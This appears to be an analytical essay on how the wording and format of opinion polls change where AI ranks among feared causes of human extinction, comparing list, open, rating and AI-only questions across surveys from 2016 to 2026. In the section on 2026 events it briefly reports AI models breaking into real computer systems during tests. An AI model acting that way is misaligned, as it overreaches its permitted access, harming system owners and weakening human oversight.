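Comparing the poll with YouGov's list suggests that this does happen. Nuclear war gets 42% when people have one choice and just over 50% when they have three, so most people who choose it seem to put it first. Pandemics rise from 8% to 26% and AI from 4% to between 12% and 16%, so people seem to add these threats after choosing the one that worries them most. The comparison is rough, because the polls were more than two years apart and YouGov's list is longer.

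In the same Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. More than four fifths of these people must have chosen another cause as the most likely, even if everyone who chose AI was among them.

People may also choose causes for reasons that have little to do with probability. One commenter in the discussion, struck by how strongly the answers followed party lines, suspected that some people were picking what a "good person" on their side was supposed to pick. That could raise the figure for climate change among Democrats and lower it among Republicans. In April 2023 neither party had a settled position on extinction from AI, so partisans had little reason to choose it to show loyalty.

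### How the options shape the result

Answers to a list question depend heavily on what else is on the list. The research company Ipsos asks Americans which catastrophes they fear. Its *Most Americans are worried about an apocalypse. But different ones* reports that when Ipsos added the collapse of American democracy and the collapse of the American economy, both options were immediately popular and drew responses away from climate change and World War III. A quarter of people were concerned about the collapse of democracy, more than about any other option.

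People may have been just as afraid of climate change as before, but they now had something they feared more. Few people chose "killer robots" either before or after.

About one person in ten chose "none of these" both before and after the change, so the share of people who weren't worried by anything on the list stayed about the same. That doesn't measure how worried the other nine in ten were, so it isn't enough to support Ipsos's interpretation that the overall level of dread was constant. The list also isn't about extinction, since it includes the collapse of democracy, which can happen without killing anyone.

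YouGov's ranking also depends on how its list divides up the dangers. In January 2022 nuclear war came first, just ahead of climate change. But in the same survey, YouGov asked whether extinction was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. 27% said technology and 51% said the environment.

These answers are consistent. The list has five options that are clearly natural or environmental: climate change, asteroids, volcanoes and tsunamis, solar flares, and the bees. Together they received 113 choices for every 100 people, compared with 50 for nuclear war and AI combined. Nuclear war comes first partly because it is a single option, while people who fear natural or environmental causes have five to choose from.

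#### What "robots" adds

AI also has only one option, oddly labelled "Robots / artificial intelligence". Putting robots first suggests metal soldiers more than a computer program that helps someone make a virus. YouGov illustrated its 2023 article with a picture from a film studio. The label could raise or lower the figure, since some people may choose the option because they remember a film, while others who are worried about AI may pass over it because robots sound silly. None of these surveys tested the label against plain "artificial intelligence", although it would be easy to show each version to half the sample.

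The wording stayed the same from 2016 to 2025, so it can't by itself explain why AI rose. But respondents probably understand it differently now. In 2016 few people had used anything they would call AI, and respondents may have reacted mainly to the word "robots". By 2023 many people had talked to a chatbot.

The options also overlap. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly germ could choose "a pandemic", and someone who fears a computer launching missiles by mistake could choose "nuclear war". They can tick AI as well, but they don't have to, and its label doesn't mention that AI could cause other items on the list. The figure for AI therefore probably leaves out some people who worry about its misuse.

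#### Zombies and aliens

YouGov included zombies as a joke option in its 2016 survey, left them out in January 2022 and had restored them by 2025. Very few people choose zombies, so these changes can't have affected the other figures by much.

The joke options might matter more for how they affect people's view of AI. When a list runs from nuclear war to zombies, people may treat its less familiar items as fiction, and in 2016 AI was one of those items. Nobody seems to have tested this. A religious apocalypse is a serious option for some people, even if it may look like a joke to unbelievers. In YouGov's September survey, 14% of Americans expected the end of the world described in the Book of Revelation to come in their lifetime.

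The zombie and alien options help show how many answers are random. People who click without reading should choose every option about equally often. If they do, random clicking could account for at most 2 percentage points of the 12–16% who chose AI, because aliens, the least popular option, got 2% in both American surveys.

Joke answers are harder to rule out. In September, 8% of Americans aged 30 to 44 chose zombies, compared with almost nobody over 45. Respondents who chose zombies as a joke may well have chosen robots for the same reason.

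## Rating each threat separately, and asking about AI alone

A rating question lets people call any number of threats likely, so AI gets much higher figures than it does when people choose from a list. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list of causes of extinction, while in a YouGov rating poll in April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. But other threats also get higher figures in ratings, so AI still ranked behind nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

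### Nine threats, one at a time

For the rating poll, YouGov questioned 1,000 American citizens online between 7 and 11 April 2023. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked how likely each of nine possible causes was to end the human race, and asked anyone who didn't call a cause "impossible" how concerned they were about it.

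The table shows the share of respondents who called each cause at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and the share who were at least somewhat concerned about it. A dash marks a figure missing from YouGov's article.

| Possible cause | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| A pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
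| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% | – |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth by concern but apparently only seventh by likelihood, just ahead of infertility and aliens. If so, at least as many people thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity as thought AI was, though fewer were concerned about an asteroid. Perhaps they were thinking of the distant future. The difference was even bigger for an act of God, which at least 20% of Americans thought likely to end humanity but weren't concerned about. Some believers may even look forward to it.

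AI is the only cause in the table with a higher figure for concern than for likelihood. The 2-point difference could be chance, but it fits a common attitude to new technology. People can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still be uneasy because they can't rule it out.

AI's rank depends partly on how YouGov divided the threats. Nuclear weapons and world war take two of the four places above AI, though many people probably picture a world war as a nuclear one. If YouGov had combined them, AI would have ranked fourth by concern. Chance matters less, because the 6-point gap between climate change and AI is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size. AI's 4-point lead over an act of God may not be.

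The nine figures for concern add up to 418%, so the average American was concerned about just over four of the nine causes. Only 17% weren't concerned about any. People who worried about AI usually had several other worries, and the poll doesn't show which worry they would have ranked first.

### More concern about the causes than about the end

YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the possibility of the human race ending, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Higher shares were then concerned about nuclear weapons (66%) and AI (46%) ending the human race. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but had not said they were concerned when asked about extinction in general.

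YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Humanity being ended by nuclear weapons can't be more probable than humanity being ended by any cause, but it is easier to picture.

Another possible reason is that people don't answer the exact question. Someone who fears a nuclear attack on their city may say they are concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, because that question is the only place in the survey to express their fear. Similarly, some of the 46% may have been thinking about jobs or fake videos. In either case, naming a threat raises the concern people report, possibly more for some threats than for others.

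### Young people and AI users

Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the AI users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

Age might explain much of the difference. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. If the people who used AI tools in April 2023 were mostly young, they would have been more concerned than non-users even if using AI had no effect on their concern. Concern about nuclear weapons fits this explanation, because it didn't vary with age either. YouGov doesn't compare users and non-users of the same age, which would test this.

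Younger people were also more concerned about extinction in general (62% of under-30s, compared with 29% of those 65 and over). Thirty percent of the younger group thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the older group. The age gap in concern about AI therefore partly reflects a broader difference in concern about extinction.

### Harm short of extinction

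AI also ranked low in an earlier survey. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about global risks, which their questionnaire (in Appendix B of their report) defined as things that could have "a significant negative impact for at least 10 percent of the world's population". Each person rated five risks, chosen at random from a set of 15 and shown one at a time.

People first gave the chance of the risk happening within ten years, choosing one of seven bands from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". They then rated how bad its impact would be, from minimal (0) to catastrophic (4). To calculate averages, Zhang and Dafoe gave each band a single value, such as 30% for the band from 20% to 40%. These are eight of the 15 results from *Appendix C*:

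| Global risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

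AI tied with synthetic biology, which includes genetic engineering, for last place on likelihood. It ranked second from last on impact, ahead of only the failure to address climate change. AI and synthetic biology are about level at the bottom of all 15 threats when likelihood is multiplied by impact, a rough measure of expected harm.

The likelihood ranking reflects the frequency of events as much as people's fear of them. Natural disasters came first, which is unsurprising because earthquakes and other disasters kill large numbers of people in most decades. Weapons of mass destruction came near the bottom for likelihood but first for impact, so their position depends heavily on whether threats are ranked by likelihood or impact.

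Respondents also disagreed a lot about AI's impact, which its low average doesn't show. About 15% thought the consequences would be catastrophic, the same share as for a conflict between major countries. AI's average was lower because 22% expected a minimal or minor impact, compared with 6% for a conflict. Another 15% said they didn't know how bad AI's impact would be, one of the highest shares for any of the risks. In 2018 most Americans had never used a chatbot, and many of them may have had no idea what harm AI could do.

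People in Zhang and Dafoe's survey thought particular harms from AI were more likely than harm from AI in general. In another part of the survey, they estimated on average a 58% chance that the failure of a critical AI system would affect large numbers of people around the world, and a 71% chance that AI surveillance would. The average for "harmful consequences of AI" was 45%. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the general question described widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, which is a stricter condition. Still, the pattern resembles the one in YouGov's poll, where people were more concerned about particular causes of extinction than about extinction itself.

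The survey also gives some evidence on whether the word "robots" changes people's answers, as it might in YouGov's list. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management, showing each person only one version. Agreement ranged from 81% to 85% across the three versions, a difference that could easily be chance. But careful management is a mild proposal that most people accept, so the wording could still affect answers about extinction.

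#### Six threats that Congress asked about

*U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, by the research organisation RAND, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, severe changes to the climate, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. RAND had already assessed the same six for the US government, because a 2022 act of Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risk.

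In that assessment, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* summarises, RAND's specialists expected the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay the same or fall over the next decade. The risk from the other four threats appeared to be rising, but they thought AI was too uncertain to judge confidently how much its risk would change. This uncertainty makes it hard to say whether the public rates the risk from AI too high or too low. AI has no record comparable to the one scientists use to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

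#### Fears in 2026

More recent ratings come from Chapman University in California, which asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things. The 2026 survey of 1,221 adults was conducted online from 7 to 21 April, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. Most of the items are much less serious than extinction. Corrupt government officials came first, with 61.1% afraid or very afraid, followed by US involvement in another world war with 58%. AI harming the political process was third with 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy was seventh with 49.7%.

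Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans fear AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change. Fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships came just behind climate change. The article's broader claim, that Americans are now more afraid of AI than of climate change, therefore depends on which harm from AI people have in mind. War ranked above every fear about AI, by at least 6 points.

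Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that the survey's margin of error is 3.79 points, which is too large to reliably order the fears ranked third to tenth.

AI's arrival in the top ten also doesn't show that people have become more afraid of it. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) shows that 49.2% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, too few to put it in that year's top ten. In 2026, 49.7% was enough for seventh place, partly because some other fears had declined. Fear of corrupt officials, for example, fell 8 points from 69.1% in 2025.

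In this survey, people who used AI were less afraid of it, whereas YouGov found in 2023 that they were more afraid. About 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Regular users may have changed between 2023 and 2026, from a small group of enthusiasts to a much broader public. Or using AI may be linked to more fear of extinction but less fear of political harm. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

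#### People who rate everything high

One weakness of ratings is that some people rate every danger high. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a study in which about one American in three saw the end of the world as personal and imminent. People who expected it in their lifetime tended to see climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe, and feared them more. If more people came to expect the end of the world, the rating for AI would rise even if nobody had changed their mind about AI in particular. Unlike a question about AI alone, a survey that covers several threats can reveal this, because the other ratings would rise too.

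### Questions about AI alone

Many of the highest figures in headlines come from questions about AI alone. The table shows several US examples. The first three rows use the same wording, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
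| MarketingProfs report, November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |

Concern may have fallen slightly before it rose. YouGov (2023) found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned in April. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, the figures were 18% and 25%. The questions asked just before this one in April may explain part of that small drop, although YouGov changed them in a second April poll and got almost the same result.

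The drop to 36% a year later, in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, is too large to be due to chance if the samples were comparable. By then ChatGPT was two years old, and people may have got used to it. Still, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned.

#### The gap between liberals and conservatives

YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, to 61%, but hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. In 2023, conservatives had been more concerned than liberals by 3 points.

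A change this large in one group may not change the national figure much. If liberals made up a quarter of Americans and nobody else had changed their mind, the national figure would have risen by only about 5 points.

Other polls from the same month also found Democrats more worried, but the size of the gap depended on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The gap was much smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

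The Politico gap is smaller partly because the 63% combines three different answers. The Blaze divides respondents by their 2024 presidential vote. On both the left and the right, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and nearly equal shares saw a moderate risk (29% on the left and 27% on the right). Almost all of the difference was in the middle answer, with 26% on the left and 17% on the right seeing a "significant" risk.

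#### What the answers offer

The 63% figure also depends partly on the scale. It combines the top three of five answers. The other two were a very small risk (15%) and no risk (7%), and the remaining 15% of respondents weren't sure. "Moderate" was the middle answer, which people without a firm opinion often choose. A scale with more steps between "moderate" and "very small" would probably have produced a lower figure.

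Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also changes "risk" into "fear", although someone can see a moderate risk without being afraid. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk but didn't support a pause.

Quinnipiac's poll that September found a higher figure, with 73% concerned about AI. But in The Argument's poll, also from 2026, only about a quarter of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. These results don't necessarily conflict, since people can be concerned about a danger without seeing a moderate risk of it, and can do either without expecting it to happen.

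Some survey questions mention other threats without asking people to compare them with AI. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed.

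The 70% of voters who agreed with the statement did not necessarily think AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone who considers nuclear war ten times more dangerous could still agree that both should be priorities. The statement also combines two claims, that extinction from AI is a real risk and that it deserves attention worldwide, and people can agree with it mainly because of the second.

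A poll that asks only about AI can't show how AI ranks against other threats. Two YouGov polls in April 2023 both found 46% of Americans concerned about AI, but only the second, which also rated eight other threats, showed that AI ranked fifth. The 63% in September 2026 likewise doesn't show whether AI has overtaken pandemics and climate change, because concern about those threats may have risen too.

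### Did the events of 2026 cause the rise?

From late July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In September, several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development. According to Interfax, he also argued for independent auditors to examine companies' safety standards. The Blaze reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted to pace development.

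Politicians were soon arguing about the warnings. President Trump said he saw no threat from AI, while Democrats called for tighter control. On 15 September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, were the main speakers at a forum in Washington on the dangers of AI. Public First was finishing its fieldwork for Politico the same day.

At least part of the rise in concern seen in September's high figures came before all this news. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* dates the latest survey to 22–28 June, before the incidents became public.

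Among all Democrats, the share was 46% in both 2023 and 2024, 51% in 2025 and 56% in June 2026, so it had been rising for at least a year before the summer's events.

Pew asked about AI in daily life, not extinction, but the 18-point rise in concern it found among liberal Democrats was close to the 19-point rise in liberals' concern about extinction. Perhaps liberals had come to dislike AI in general, for reasons such as jobs, and this affected their answers about extinction. Pew found that 75% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 58% in 2024, while Republicans' expectations barely changed.

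YouGov's figure for conservatives was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, which is harder to explain. If frightening news was the main reason others became more worried, conservatives should have become more worried too, since most of them presumably heard it.

Trump's reassurances may have cancelled out the effect of the news. Or conservatives may have become less worried about extinction by the spring and then more worried over the summer. Pew did find that concern about AI in daily life fell 14 points among conservative Republicans between 2023 and June 2026. But YouGov's two figures are three years apart, so they can't show whether concern about extinction fell and then rose again.

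Americans' overall level of concern about AI had hardly changed by June 2026. Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The total held steady because changes among Democrats and Republicans largely cancelled each other out. If concern rose nationwide in 2026, most of the increase probably came after June.

There is some evidence that concern about AI rose after the first incidents became public. YouGov described American concern as "rising quickly" in the second half of September, and reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings. The share of Americans who named AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's open question rose by 10 points between December 2025 and August 2026, though that period includes seven months before the first incidents became public. The Politico poll has no earlier result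 to compare with, so it can't show whether concern changed.

A sudden rise in concern about AI would not be surprising. Analysts at The Argument expected that public opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real, and worried that a crisis might be needed to move it. The invasion of Ukraine quickly raised fear of nuclear war, and YouGov's surveys just before and after it made the cause fairly clear. No similar pair of surveys on AI exists for the events of 2026.

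The news probably increased concern about AI, but it can't explain the liberal shift, which Pew had already measured in June. It is also unclear whether AI has moved up relative to other threats. War has been in the news too, and it rose from sixth place in Chapman University's 2025 survey to second in April 2026. One of the survey's leaders linked that rise to the conflict with Iran. No pollster appears to have asked people to rate AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change since the summer. Repeating YouGov's nine questions from April 2023 would be a simple way to find out whether AI has moved up.

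## Why the form of the question changes AI's place

In 2023, from 4% to 46% of people picked AI as a danger to humanity, depending on how the pollster asked. The table lists that year's results alongside each poll's figure for nuclear war or nuclear weapons.

| Form of question | Country and date | AI | Nuclear | AI answers per 10 nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list | US, April | 4% | 42% | 1 |
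| Open question, three answers | US, April | 12% | – | – |
| Up to three choices from a list | Britain, mid-2023 | 17% | 55% | 3 |
| Rating of concern | US, April | 46% | 66% | 7 |

The Existential Risk Observatory reported no figure for nuclear war from its open question. When Elsey and Moss asked an open question in Britain a year later, people named AI about one-fifth as often as nuclear weapons.

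Every threat gets a higher figure when people rate each one than when they choose only one, but the increase is much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons. The nuclear figure rises by about half, while AI's rises more than elevenfold. The polls also differ in country, wording and panel, so the table can't show how much of this is due to the form of the question, although simple arithmetic shows that the form could account for all of it.

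### One hundred people who never change their minds

In this hypothetical example, 100 people have fixed views about which threats are most likely to end humanity and whether AI is worth being concerned about, and only the question changes. The table shows how many people in each group would give AI as an answer.

| Group | View of AI | Open question | Up to three choices | One choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
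| 4 people | The most likely cause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 people | Second or third, and it comes to mind unprompted | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 people | Second or third, but they forget it unless someone mentions it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 29 people | Fourth or lower, but still a concern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 54 people | Not a concern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 100** | | **12** | **17** | **4** | **46** |

The group sizes are chosen to reproduce the 2023 figures, so the example is not evidence that the public divides this way. It only shows that all four figures can be true of the same people at the same time.

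A threat that many people worry about a little does better in ratings than in list questions. If 100 people all ranked a threat fourth, it would get 0% in both list questions but could get 100% in a rating. A threat that 30 of them ranked first and the rest dismissed would get about 30% in every form of the question. In 2023 AI looked more like a lesser worry shared by many people than the main worry of a few.

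A small change to the example makes AI's figure higher in the open question than on the list. Suppose that 8 of the 29 people who put AI fourth would put an asteroid third, but don't think of asteroids unless someone mentions them. In an open question, they have a space left and write "AI". When shown the list, they choose the asteroid instead. AI now gets 20% in the open question and still gets 17% on the list, although people's opinions are the same in both cases.

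Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people don't have ready-made attitudes as specific as survey questions require, only a mix of partly consistent ideas. If so, many respondents have no fixed ranking of threats and work one out while answering the poll.

The form of a question can reverse a ranking even when people are estimating facts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which separate groups estimated how deadly various illnesses were. People who estimated deaths per 100,000 patients put heart attacks (13,011) above cancer (10,889). A second group was told how many people had each illness and estimated how many of them died. Converted to the same scale, their answers put cancer (10,475) far above heart attacks (3,666). A third group estimated how many patients survived for each one who died. Their answers implied only 131 deaths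 per 100,000 heart attack patients, about a hundredth of the first group's figure.

### Does AI do better when a survey names it?

AI is usually expected to rank higher when a survey lists it as an option, because the list reminds people of a threat they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Research on other subjects supports this expectation.

Much of that research comes from Schuman and Presser's *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, which collects data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the main results. In most of these experiments, researchers gave different versions of a question to comparable samples, so any large difference in the answers had to come from the question.

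One experiment asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job, with some answering in their own words and others choosing from a card with five options. Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment was the choice of 59.1% of those given the card, but only 21.3% of those answering in their own words gave an answer in the closest category, stimulating work. Chances for advancement got 17.2% with the card and 1.8% without it. High pay and job security each got almost the same share in both versions, so listing an option doesn't always raise its share.

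The card's five options also left out nearly 60% of the open answers, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Schuman and Presser therefore wrote a new list based on the open answers and repeated the experiment twice. The new options still covered only 58% of open answers, and the two forms still gave different results.

The gap was much larger in another of their experiments, in which they asked people what children most need to learn to prepare for life. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, part of an online psychology textbook, 61.5% of people chose "thinking for themselves" when it was on a list, but 4.6% gave that answer when it wasn't.

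In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One version of the question listed four problems that people rarely named: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Respondents could still name something else, but 60% chose one of the four, compared with 2.4% who named any of them without the list.

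That result overstates how much a list could raise AI's ranking, because Schuman and Scott deliberately left out the popular answers. YouGov's lists include nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, which are AI's strongest competitors. A second experiment in the same paper is closer to YouGov's surveys. Schuman and Scott asked for the most important event or change of the previous 50 years, and their list included the Second World War and the Vietnam War. The share of people naming the invention of the computer still rose from 1.4% in the open version to 30% with the list. Perhaps people asked about historic events think of wars and assassinations, and don't consider a machine until they see it written down.

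#### The British comparison

The British polls fit this pattern. In summer 2024, 9% of Britons named AI in answer to Elsey and Moss's open question. YouGov had respondents choose from a list, and 17% chose AI a year before Elsey and Moss's poll and at most 16% a year after it.

The gap is wider than it looks, because the open question produced more answers. About 90% of Elsey and Moss's respondents filled all three spaces, and the average was roughly 2.9 answers each. YouGov lets people stop after one or two choices, and its respondents chose about two on average the last time it published enough figures to calculate this. Dividing each threat's figure by its survey's average gives the threat's approximate share of all the answers.

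| Threat | Open question, 2024 | Share of answers | List, 2023 | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 14% | 55% | 28% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 13% | 29% | 15% |
| AI | 9% | 3% | 17% | 9% |

Climate change and pandemics take about the same share with or without a list, as pay and job security did in the job experiment, because people think of them either way. AI's share is almost three times as high with the list. Nuclear war's share is also higher with the list, but probably for a different reason. Many people answering the open question wrote just "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately, and YouGov's list had no such option.

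These are different surveys, taken a year apart, but they are fairly good evidence that showing people a list raises AI's ranking in Britain, since both pollsters weighted their samples and allowed three answers.

### What people overlook, and what a list adds

A psychology experiment about cars helps explain why leaving an option off a list matters so much. In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), college students saw a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. They then estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. The last branch was always "all other problems".

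Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "other problems". A second group saw a diagram without those three branches. If these students had noticed what was missing, they would have given "other problems" 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%. Most of the missing 39% went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

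The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the gaps. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They gave "other problems" 21.5% when the correct figure was 44.1%, so they recovered about two fifths of the missing share, compared with a sixth for the students. With only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

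YouGov's list also has an "other" option, which 5% of Americans chose in August 2025. The car experiment suggests that if YouGov had left AI off the list, few of the 16% who chose AI would have written it under "other", and most would have picked a listed threat instead. Some people who would have chosen threats that are missing from the list, such as overpopulation and famine, presumably chose AI instead. AI's share can therefore be higher both because AI is listed and because other threats are not.

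The way a list divides up the dangers matters too. According to *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. YouGov's rating poll similarly asked about nuclear weapons and world war separately. But adding detail to a diagram changed people's judgements only slightly, so a longer description of AI wouldn't necessarily raise its figure by much.

#### Support theory

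The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results with a general theory, published in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

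P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Spelling out what a description includes usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

Suppose someone is judging whether AI or something else will end humanity. For them, "AI" has a support of 1 and "something else" has a support of 4, so AI gets 1/5, or 20%. If the pollster spells out the AI option as "AI that helps terrorists make a virus, AI that takes control of weapons, or AI that goes wrong in another way", and its support rises to 2, AI gets 2/6, or 33%. If the pollster instead spells out the alternative as "nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or something else", and its support rises to 9, AI gets 1/10, or 10%.

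The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that people judged an event more probable when the researchers spelled it out, and less probable when they spelled out its alternatives. A list of threats does both, since it names AI and the other threats. Under the theory, AI could therefore rise or fall when a list replaces an open question, depending on whether people were more likely to have forgotten AI or the other threats.

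It is also a theory of how people judge probability, while polls ask people to choose threats or say how concerned they are. Applying it to polls assumes that people choose the threats that seem most probable to them.

### The American exception

In the United States in 2025, AI instead scored higher on the open question than on a list. It got 24% on the open question in December, compared with 16% in August and 12% in September on YouGov's list. The 8-point gap with the August result has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

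Part of the gap may arise because the Observatory asks people to list three events, while YouGov lets them choose up to three. In August, every 100 Americans polled made about 208 choices from YouGov's list, and 16 of those, or 8%, were AI. If Americans fill the three spaces in an open question as reliably as Britons do, 100 of them would give about 290 answers, and 24 mentions of AI would also be 8%. Measured as a share of answers, the reversal disappears, but there is still no sign of the large rise for AI that the British polls show.

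The other options on the list may explain why. Asteroids, volcanoes and tsunamis, a religious apocalypse, the bees and solar flares together received 67 choices per 100 Americans. Many people wouldn't think of some of these if asked an open question, and they might write "AI" instead, like the eight people in the example.

The four-month gap can't explain much of the 8-point difference, unless awareness jumped that autumn. The Observatory's own series was rising by about half a point a month before December, which would account for only 2 points.

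The samples are a more serious problem. The Observatory describes no weighting, and its undated 19% for Britain and the Netherlands is about twice Elsey and Moss's figure for Britain. If its American figure were inflated to the same degree, we can roughly guess that the true one would be about 12%, which is no higher than either list result and would remove the puzzle.

Small differences in wording could also change a problem's rank. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned each of 906 Americans one of four versions of an open question and counted the first problem each person named (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

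| What the question asked for | The economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world unless someone acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Every version was an open question, yet global warming and the environment went from almost no mentions to first place. When the researchers repeated the two most different versions in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults, the share naming these issues rose from 2% to 21%. So the wording of an open question affects which issues people name. The Observatory's looser wording might add several percentage points to AI's share.

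The American figures are therefore weak evidence against the usual expectation. But they show that comparing one pollster's open-ended question with another's list question is an unreliable way to measure the effect of the list.

### More concern about one cause than about all of them

In YouGov's April 2023 rating poll, more Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (66%) than about humanity ending at all (43%). YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy.

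That label doesn't fit here, because people were saying how concerned they were, not giving probabilities. A specific event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, but it can be more concerning. Someone can dread dying in a plane crash and be calm about dying one day, since that could mean dying peacefully at 95. Likewise, human extinction includes endings that don't trouble people much, such as one a million years from now or one they see as God's plan. A person who thinks about the typical ending could reasonably be less concerned about extinction in general than about a nuclear war.

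Read more strictly, being concerned about "the possibility of the end of the human race" could mean being concerned about any way it might happen. On that reading, someone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should say yes to both, so the answers are inconsistent. It seems unlikely that many respondents worked this out while filling in a survey.

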